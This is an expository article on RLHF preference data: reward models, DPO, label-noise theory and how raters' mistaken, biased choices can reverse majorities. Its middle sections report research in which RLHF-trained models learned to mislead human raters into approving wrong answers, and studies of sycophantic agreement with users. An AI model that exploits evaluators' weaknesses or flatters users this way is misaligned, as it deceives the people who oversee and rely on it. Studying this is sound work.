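# Treating raters' mistaken preferences as structured noise in alignment data

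## Preference data, reward models and mistaken choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one they think is better. Developers collect many of these choices and adjust the model to produce more of what raters pick. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good tone, but it also passes the raters' errors on to the model. A rater who doesn't know the correct answer may pick a false one because it is longer, sounds more confident, or agrees with what they already thought, and in the data that choice looks the same as a well-informed one. Statisticians have long studied wrong labels in training data, called label noise, and several research groups have recently applied their methods to preference data. However, those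 methods may not fit the errors raters actually make.

### Collecting comparisons

Preference data consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice between them. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer typically hires a data vendor, agrees with it on detailed written instructions for the raters, and receives the comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. Developers also collect comparisons through chat products by showing ordinary users two replies and asking which is better.

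Raters often compare two answers on a scale. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic used eight points, which rules out ties, so raters had to choose even when they had no preference. Anthropic then reduced each response to a binary signal before training, as others have done. A rater who leaned slightly towards an answer and one who was certain of it therefore produce the same training data.

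Language models now do some of this rating. Lambert reports that synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive asset. As of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Calling an answer "chosen" means only that a rater found it better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong. Lambert contrasts a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no single correct answer, with a request for the name of the president of the United States, which has one that anybody can check. Comparisons of both kinds go into the same file in the same format.

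### From choices to a trained model

Most of these methods turn choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

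The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that learns these scores from comparisons. Write y⁺ for the answer the rater chose and y⁻ for the other. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

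L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the network gives a true answer a 90% chance of beating a false one. A comparison then adds about 0.1 to the loss if the rater chose the true answer and about 2.3 if the rater chose the false one. Training changes the scores to reduce the larger loss, whether the rater chose the false answer after careful thought or by mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-scoring answer wins some of the time, so scattered errors mostly shrink the estimated gaps between answers. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are worse, because they raise the score of that kind.

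In the classic procedure the reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model π generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that π generates. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the model close to the sort of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where an unpenalised model might collapse onto single high-scoring answers. β sets the strength of the penalty. With β near zero, the model puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answer, and with a very large β it hardly moves from π₀.

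The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct the model's errors. The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If a false answer scores 1 higher than a true one, training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Raising β shrinks that factor, but it also shrinks, in the same way, the advantage training gives to answers that deserve their high scores.

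Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves:

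L(DPO) = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more strongly the model currently favors the rejected answer, the larger the update. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because without it the language model can degenerate. But when the rater was wrong, the weighting makes the update largest where the model had already ranked the two answers correctly.

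### Mistakes, tastes, slips and empty answers

The idea that a sincere choice can be mistaken predates machine learning. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences, which show in their choices and statements, from the informed preferences they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He called an actual preference mistaken if it disagreed with the informed one. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best treatment and B would do almost nothing for him, so his informed preference is for A.

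In training data, a mistaken preference is a choice that the rater would reverse after learning the relevant facts. The checked preference is the choice the rater would make knowing those facts. Both definitions keep the rater's own aims fixed, such as Ron's wish to get well, and change only what the rater knows. The drawback, which Harsanyi acknowledged, is that informed preferences are theoretical constructs and, unlike choices, can't be observed directly.

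Unlike a mistaken preference, a difference of taste doesn't change when the rater learns more facts. If a reader likes one goldfish poem better than the other, a procedure that "corrected" the choice would erase a real preference. A careless click is different from both, because the information needed to pick the better answer was already on the screen and the rater would correct the choice on a second look.

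Raters also answer questions on which they have no view, simply because someone asked. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange on separate occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which a person scored a "Hello" and its stock reply at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like preferences the rater had formed on the spot, and 4 looked like confusion or careless reading, as when a rater gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. These proportions can't be generalized to other preference data, because the sample is small and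 contains only inconsistent scores, and the sorting rests on the researchers' judgement. The cases do show that one dataset can contain quite different kinds of responses.

That study mainly tests for consistency, and a mistaken preference can be perfectly consistent. Someone who believes a popular myth will choose the answer that repeats it whenever the question is asked and however it is worded. Asking again exposes slips and empty answers, but it takes someone who knows the facts to expose a mistake.

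Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that no single noise model should cover all these cases, however many parameters it has, because different kinds of response need different treatment. A response that carries no information about the rater's values should be excluded, while one that carries some information under a particular framing may still be usable. This argument seems right for non-attitudes. If there is no checked preference, the recorded choice can't be the reverse of it, so an error rate has no clear meaning. The argument is weaker for mistaken preferences, which have a definite correct version even if nobody has written it down.

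### The vocabulary of label noise

In the study of label noise, the clean label is the one an example should have, and the recorded label is the one it has in the data. For a comparison, the clean label is the checked preference and the recorded label is the rater's choice. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that the rater's choice is the opposite of the checked preference. Researchers classify noise by what the flip rate depends on, but their names for the kinds vary. The "random" terms in the last column are from *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014), which borrowed them from the statistics of missing data.

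| Kind of noise | What the flip rate depends on | Example in comparisons | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing; it is the same for every comparison | Slips of the mouse | Symmetric; completely at random |
| Class-conditional | Only which label is the clean one | A habit of clicking the left-hand answer | Class-dependent; at random |
| Feature-dependent | Properties of the prompt or the answers | A pull towards confident tone | Instance-dependent; not at random |

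Class-conditional noise, the middle row, matters less here than in most of machine learning. People labeling photographs may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In a comparison, the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", so class-conditional noise covers little beyond raters' habit of favoring an answer because of its position.

Authors use "instance-dependent" in two senses. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use it only for a flip rate that varies between examples but, on any one example, is the same whichever label is clean. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses it for a flip rate that may depend on both the example and the clean label. Only the wider sense covers a pull towards confident tone, because if the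 second answer in a comparison is the confident one, raters will flip often when their checked preference is the first answer and seldom when it is the second.

Even in the wider sense, theorists usually require the two flip rates to add up to less than one on every example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that this requirement keeps the recorded label informative about the true one on each example, rather than only in agreement with it on average.

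Early work on preference data assumed a simple kind of noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that every true preference flips with the same probability, below one half. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject that assumption as ungrounded and let the flip rate vary with the content. In their model, the rater first labels according to a true intention, and something may then flip the label. They name distraction and malicious tampering as causes, and say that noise usually comes from such external factors rather than from errors in the human decision.

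That account fits a careless click better than it fits Ron. A rater who sincerely believes the false answer never had the correct label in mind, so there was nothing to flip. The two-stage picture can still be used for the calculation, with the checked preference as its first stage, and the algebra is the same. But nobody chose the clean label in this case, so the trainer has to learn about it from something other than the rater's intentions.

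### A true answer and a confident one

Suppose raters compare two answers to a factual question, where answer A is true but hedged and answer B is false but confident. Raters who had checked the facts would choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons.

The other 25 choices are not mistakes. Some people who know that B contains an error will still prefer it, perhaps because the error does not matter for their purpose and they find A's qualifications tiresome. Menon and colleagues allow for this by defining noise as uncertainty added during labelling, on top of any uncertainty the clean labels may already have. A successful correction would therefore recover 75, not 100, because reaching 100 would mean overruling people's tastes.

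Ordinary raters have not checked the facts, and some who would otherwise have chosen A will choose B because it is confidently worded. The developer sees only the recorded choices and has to estimate from them how many raters would have chosen A after checking. Chowdhury and colleagues assume for their theory that the trainer already knows the flip rate, the share of preferences recorded the wrong way round. In practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying different values on held-out data. Frénay and Kabán describe a noise model in which infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. Only prior information can decide between them, so the result is only as good as that information. Can errors like the preference for B be modelled as noise whose rate depends on features of the answers? If so, who supplies the knowledge needed to correct for them?

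## Measuring where and how raters go wrong

Someone has to measure raters' errors before a trainer can correct them, and the usual quality checks are poorly suited to finding mistaken beliefs. Asking the same rater again catches slips but not sincere mistakes, and asking a second rater exposes a false belief only if the second rater doesn't share it. When most raters share a false belief, the only way to detect it is to compare their choices with an answer established by more reliable means.

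A little arithmetic shows how completely agreement can hide a shared mistake. Take comparisons in which one answer is true and any informed rater would choose it, and suppose that each rater independently picks the false one with probability ε. Two raters then agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

When two raters choose between two answers and each independently errs with probability ε, they agree 82% of the time whether ε is 0.1 or 0.9. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of comparison could show 82% agreement throughout and still favour the wrong answer in half its rows.

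Published agreement rates leave the same ambiguity. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites rates of 73 to 77% for comparisons of text summaries and 63% for comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. If every comparison had one correct answer and every rater had the same flip rate, 63% agreement would fit a flip rate of about 24% or about 76%. The lower figure is probably right for most questions, but choosing it relies on a prior belief that raters usually choose well, and that belief is least safe where a false answer sounds better than a true one. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because raters with different tastes can disagree without anybody being mistaken.

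### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues provide some of the best recent data on inconsistency. They applied the same 15-point threshold, this time to each person's scores for similar items, and found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Besides excluding non-attitudes, they recommend cautiously interpreting preferences formed on the spot, repairing the task where the measurement failed, and training on the genuine preferences that remain.

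The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differed in how harmful they were and deserved different scores. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Part of this gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better,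 and they say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

A filter that removes inconsistent raters keeps a rater who firmly believes a myth. It also keeps one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, and so answers a different question from the one intended. Filtering can even make the labels less accurate. If four of ten raters are convinced of the myth, two know the facts, and four are unsure but pick the true answer three times in four, the false answer gets half the votes on average. Removing the four unsure raters for inconsistency raises its share to two-thirds.

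*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that asking raters to explain their choices would catch their errors. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices, but on a fifth of the trials the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rival answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

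The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the rater had good grounds. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless, because the swap came after the choice, the participants no longer had both answers in front of them, and ordinary annotation projects don't swap answers without telling the rater. The same participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56% of the time. Without an independent check on those labels, nobody can tell whether the participants or the labels were wrong when they disagreed.

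### What averaging leaves in

Collecting more ratings per comparison is the usual remedy for noisy raters, and against random error it works. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people score pairs of answers to 100 prompts, some reading the answers as text and others hearing them as synthetic speech. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves, as opposed to differences between raters and chance. For text, a single rater's reliability was 0.24. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters, where r is the figure for one:

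k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With nine raters this comes to 0.74, just below what researchers conventionally call good, and Broukhim and colleagues found almost exactly that value. The figures for speech were slightly higher, at 0.31 for one rater and 0.81 for the average.

But "variation that comes from the answers" includes every feature that sways raters in the same way. If everyone gives longer answers a few extra points, raters will agree more and the reliability figure will rise. In the study, text raters and speech raters were each reasonably consistent as a group, yet the two groups had the same favourite on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Many prompts produced near-ties, and agreement was higher when only clear winners were counted. Still, high reliability within a group shows only that the group would produce similar ratings again under the same conditions,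 not that the ratings are right.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under prolonged strain, for example after reading disturbing material for hours, may favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the reassuring answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f·δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. Using a hundred times as many raters would not reduce this shift if f and δ stayed the same.

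A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between two scores under the Bradley–Terry model. With the penalty β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by about 3.3 in the trained model. Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters come in groups of n whose judgements have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)·ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate precisely but doesn't change its size.

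All these values are illustrative. The paper proposes an audit and contains no data from human raters. Its planned pilot would test only whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, using text generated by three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. Testing the one prediction directly about raters, that their preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content, would require private records from the companies that employ them. Public data often lacks the necessary information. In *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a French government project with over 250,000 votes, users need no account and leave only a short-term session identifier, so nobody can follow one rater over weeks. For now, the prediction is a good reason to keep rater identities and timestamps, but it is too untested to justify correcting the data.

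### Judgements checked against known answers

To measure systematic error, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know but the raters don't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Several readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers checked the programs with a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average. Thirty-five freelancers judged the arguments and ten students judged the programs.

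For each task, the researchers compared 250 outputs from before RLHF with 250 from after. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of that task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

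| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Rater error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgements of this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

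Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. There were roughly 100 of these per task, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 points, but the rises are too large to be chance. After training, raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers in question answering. This is majority reversal, where errors are so frequent that most recorded judgements favour the wrong answer, and a vote among such raters would tend to confirm the mistake. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because raters used their full three minutes both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training.

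Wen and colleagues also trained the model on a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their approval of wrong outputs grew far less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The researchers concluded that flaws in those rewards had led the model to exploit human weaknesses.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the question-answering setup made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly. The reward models never saw the passage. The model under training saw a version cut so short that 86 to 88% of the time it didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they re-ran the Chatbot Arena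 setting with full passages and a newer model, among other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. The second point is partly convincing, but they should have explained this in their own paper. The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the programming result.

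Much of the evidence is still useful for measuring raters. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF will produce misleading answers at anything like this rate, but it doesn't change how people judged those answers. With the passage in front of them and a bonus for accuracy, raters approved 65 to 70% of the false ones. The results apply less easily to comparisons, since these raters judged single outputs rather than choosing between two.

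More time helps raters less than one might think. In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI, 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. The original explanation was that people cross-examined the model. But the 399 conversations about factual questions had fewer human turns when they ended in a correct answer (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people who asked nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that beats either party alone but involves no checking. A reading task in the same experiment, where prior knowledge was useless, showed no such pattern.

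They then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people discussed hard questions with a model and got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. Showing people arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw the model's answer, knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had research suggestions from the model. The model got 75% of the questions right. Participants got 74% right without the suggestions and 73% with them.

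On the 12 questions the model got wrong, people were on average *more* confident in its answer after their research than before. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research had some value. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

If a source is right three times in four and a rater's search turns up no objection, a little extra confidence seems reasonable. The mistake is giving the failed search too much weight, since a layperson can easily look for 20 minutes and miss the relevant rule of evidence. Whether this counts as a bias hardly matters for training data. Either way, the errors favor whatever the model said, and raters share them, so agreement checks would detect few of them.

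### Tone, length and agreement with the user

Early evidence that an answer's tone can lead raters astray comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers generated outputs of varying assertiveness and complexity and asked people to rate them. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. Assertiveness also distorted their error-spotting, which is the more troublesome finding for someone training a model. If a confident tone makes people overlook errors even when they are asked to find them, a second team of ordinary raters marking mistakes will have the same bias it was supposed to measure.

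Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may really be more useful. Broukhim and colleagues' comparison of text with speech partly gets around this problem. Longer answers earned higher ratings in both, but the estimated effect was about 40% larger in text. Since the words were identical, at least some of the effect must depend on presentation. However, the difference between text and speech only just reached statistical significance, and it may arise because listeners tire of long recordings, not because readers overrate long texts. The same raters also gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second.

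*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a logistic regression to predict raters' choices from those features. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out data, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 points.

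Users are often right, so raters who prefer agreement are not always making a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. A language model labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each answer endorsed it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of a human majority on 275 of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

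| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the raters' preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena the preference is strongest on this group of invalid claims, where agreement does the most harm. Raters for Community Alignment, drawn from five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotation setup explains part of the difference, since HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters had written theirs. A trainer who measured agreement bias in one dataset and used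 the result to correct another could easily adjust in the wrong direction. A reward model trained on such data may also learn to favour agreement in general, including where raters had good reason to prefer it.

### Error rates by feature and direction

What a noise model needs from all this is a flip rate for each feature that matters, counted separately for each direction. Counting flips means comparing each recorded choice with the checked preference, which isn't always for the true answer. One way is to show raters the relevant facts and see which choices they reverse. Here is how the result might look for confident tone, with invented figures:

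| The checked preference is for | Audited comparisons | Flipped choices | Flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hedged answer | 400 | 140 | 35% (30–40%) |
| The confident answer | 400 | 20 | 5% (3–8%) |
| Either answer, where tone is equal | 400 | 60 | 15% (12–19%) |

Pooling the rows would give a flip rate of 18%, which is about half the true rate where confidence misleads people and more than three times the true rate where it points them to the better answer.

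The sample sizes matter as much as the percentages. With 100 comparisons in the first row instead of 400, the interval would run from about 26% to 45%. Auditing more features also requires more comparisons, which are expensive to audit. Tone, length and agreement with the user, each in two directions, make eight combinations, or 3,200 audited comparisons at 400 per combination. Correlated errors reduce the effective sample size further. If 400 judgements come from ten raters who judge 40 comparisons each, and errors by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for grouped raters makes them equivalent to about 82 independent judgements.

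Reward-model accuracy can't replace these counts. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers was far more sensitive. It halved at 16% wrong labels for a smaller model and at 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact.

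Raters' error rates also go out of date when the model changes. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the same pool of raters approved 47% of one model's wrong answers and 70% of its successor's. A table of error rates compiled from last year's outputs may therefore badly understate how often raters approve wrong answers from this year's model.

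## Writing the errors down as a noise model

Given an audit's flip rate for each direction, one line of algebra predicts the recorded choices. A true answer that three-quarters of informed raters prefer can lose among ordinary raters, even if every rater is more likely than not to choose as they would after checking. Whether this happens depends more on the direction of the errors than on their number. A noise model therefore has to be clear about direction, but the usual word for it, "asymmetric", has at least three meanings.

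### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

Noise is asymmetric when flips are more common in one direction than the other. In comparisons, direction may refer to the answers' positions on the screen, to which answer is true, or to which has some persuasive feature.

A rater who tends to click the left-hand answer makes more mistakes when the better answer is on the right. This habit doesn't depend on the answers' content. If the developer randomly orders the answers, the habit is as likely to help each one as to hurt it.

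Asymmetry by truth means that raters flip more often when their checked preference is for the true answer than when it is for the false one. Developers care most about this pattern, but an answer's truth can't be what causes the flips, because raters who don't know which answer is true can only respond to something visible, such as a confident tone. Their errors favour false answers only if the false answers in that dataset tend to be the confident ones.

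Suppose raters flip 40% of the time when their checked preference is for the hedged answer and 5% of the time when it is for the confident one. Among comparisons where the checked preference is for the true answer, if the true answer is the hedged one 80% of the time, the flip rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. If a newer model states most of its true answers confidently, so that the true answer is the hedged one only 20% of the time, the flip rate drops to 12%, even though the raters' behavior hasn't changed. A trainer who had recorded only the 33% rate would now overcorrect. The separate rates for hedged and confident answers would still be usable, as long as raters kept reacting to tone in the same way.

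The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this error "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. It suggests fact-checking, expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved sources, all of which bring in knowledge from outside the comparison.

### How a true answer loses the vote

Return to answer A, which is true but hedged, and answer B, which is false but confident. Let p be the share of raters who would choose A after checking the facts, here 0.75. Let ε_A be the flip rate when the checked preference is A, and ε_B the flip rate when it is B. A rater can end up choosing A either by preferring A and not flipping, or by preferring B and flipping, so the recorded share for A is

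q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p)

If ε_A = 0.40, ε_B = 0.05, and 75 of 100 raters would choose A after checking, then on average 30 of those 75 pick B by mistake and 1.25 of the other 25 pick A by mistake. A gets 45 + 1.25 = 46.25 votes and B gets 53.75, so q = 0.4625. This is majority reversal, even though both flip rates are below one half and fewer than a third of the choices are mistaken.

These raters would produce a better result if they made more mistakes in A's favour. If ε_B rose to 0.40, they would err at the same rate in both directions. A would still lose 30 votes but would now gain 10, and would win with 55. The right answer would then win despite 40 mistakes in 100 votes, whereas it loses with 31 mistakes because nearly all of them favour B.

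Setting q to one half and solving for p gives the support that A needs among informed raters:

p = (½ − ε_B) / (1 − ε_A − ε_B) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.818

A loses among ordinary raters unless about 82% of informed raters prefer it. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this threshold for class-conditional noise. Menon and colleagues proved the formula for q when flip rates vary between examples.

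A trainer who knows both rates can invert the formula, as p = (q − ε_B) / (1 − ε_A − ε_B), and recover 0.75. But if the trainer swaps the two rates, the formula gives 0.11, and the trainer concludes that nearly nine in ten informed raters prefer the false answer.

When the two directions share one flip rate ε, the formula simplifies to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

For any ε below one half, this shrinks the majority without reversing it. Menon and colleagues showed that the same is true even if ε varies between comparisons, provided that the rate is equal in both directions within each one. Such variation is roughly what happens when some questions are harder than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference noise as typically instance-dependent, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. Its method flags 39% of the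 labels in HH-RLHF as noisy. That figure is an estimate, but even if all the flagged labels were wrong, no majority would be reversed if each comparison's flip rate were below one half and equal in both directions.

Noise of this kind still distorts the sizes of majorities. If 90% of informed raters prefer one answer but the question is hard and raters flip 30% of the time, the recorded share is 66%. An easier question with 70% informed support and a 5% flip rate has a recorded share of 68%, so the weaker preference looks stronger. Reward models learn their score gaps from the sizes of these majorities, and the size of a gap determines how far reinforcement learning shifts the language model. Menon and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a model that can fit any function, while the Bradley–Terry model can fit only differences between scores.

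If both flip rates are below one half, errors can reverse the majority only when informed raters disagree to some extent. If all of them preferred A, q would be 0.60 and A would win. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about labels in general. It calls noise "benign" where the most common recorded label is still the right one and "malignant" where it isn't. Earlier theory often assumed that each example has one certain clean label. Under that assumption, malignant cases can't occur as long as each label is more likely to stay the same than to change into any particular other label. The assumption fits preference data poorly, because people's tastes differ even when they know the facts. And if informed raters are unanimous, a flip rate above one half will still reverse the majority. Such rates are plausible, since raters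 in the study by Wen and colleagues approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers a model gave to questions after training, although they were judging single answers rather than comparing two.

### What swapping the answers can fix

Preference data has a symmetry that labelled photographs lack. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label changes nothing, since "A beat B" and "B lost to A" mean the same thing. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this symmetry to argue that asymmetric noise in comparisons is equivalent to symmetric noise. If that held for every kind of asymmetry, directional errors would need no special treatment.

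Let π be the share of comparisons in which the checked preference is for the answer listed first, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the flip rates when it is for the first and the second answer. Now swap each comparison, label included, with probability one half. The reward model's score gap changes sign along with the label, so the training loss stays the same. After the swaps, each position holds the preferred answer half the time, and both positions have the same flip rate:

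π·ε₁ + (1 − π)·ε₂

Nishimori and colleagues give an example in which the first answer is better in 80% of comparisons. Raters flip only when the second answer is better, and they do so in half of those cases, so the average flip rate is 10%. Based on the lemma this example illustrates, the researchers train with symmetric losses, a family of loss functions that tolerate uniform noise.

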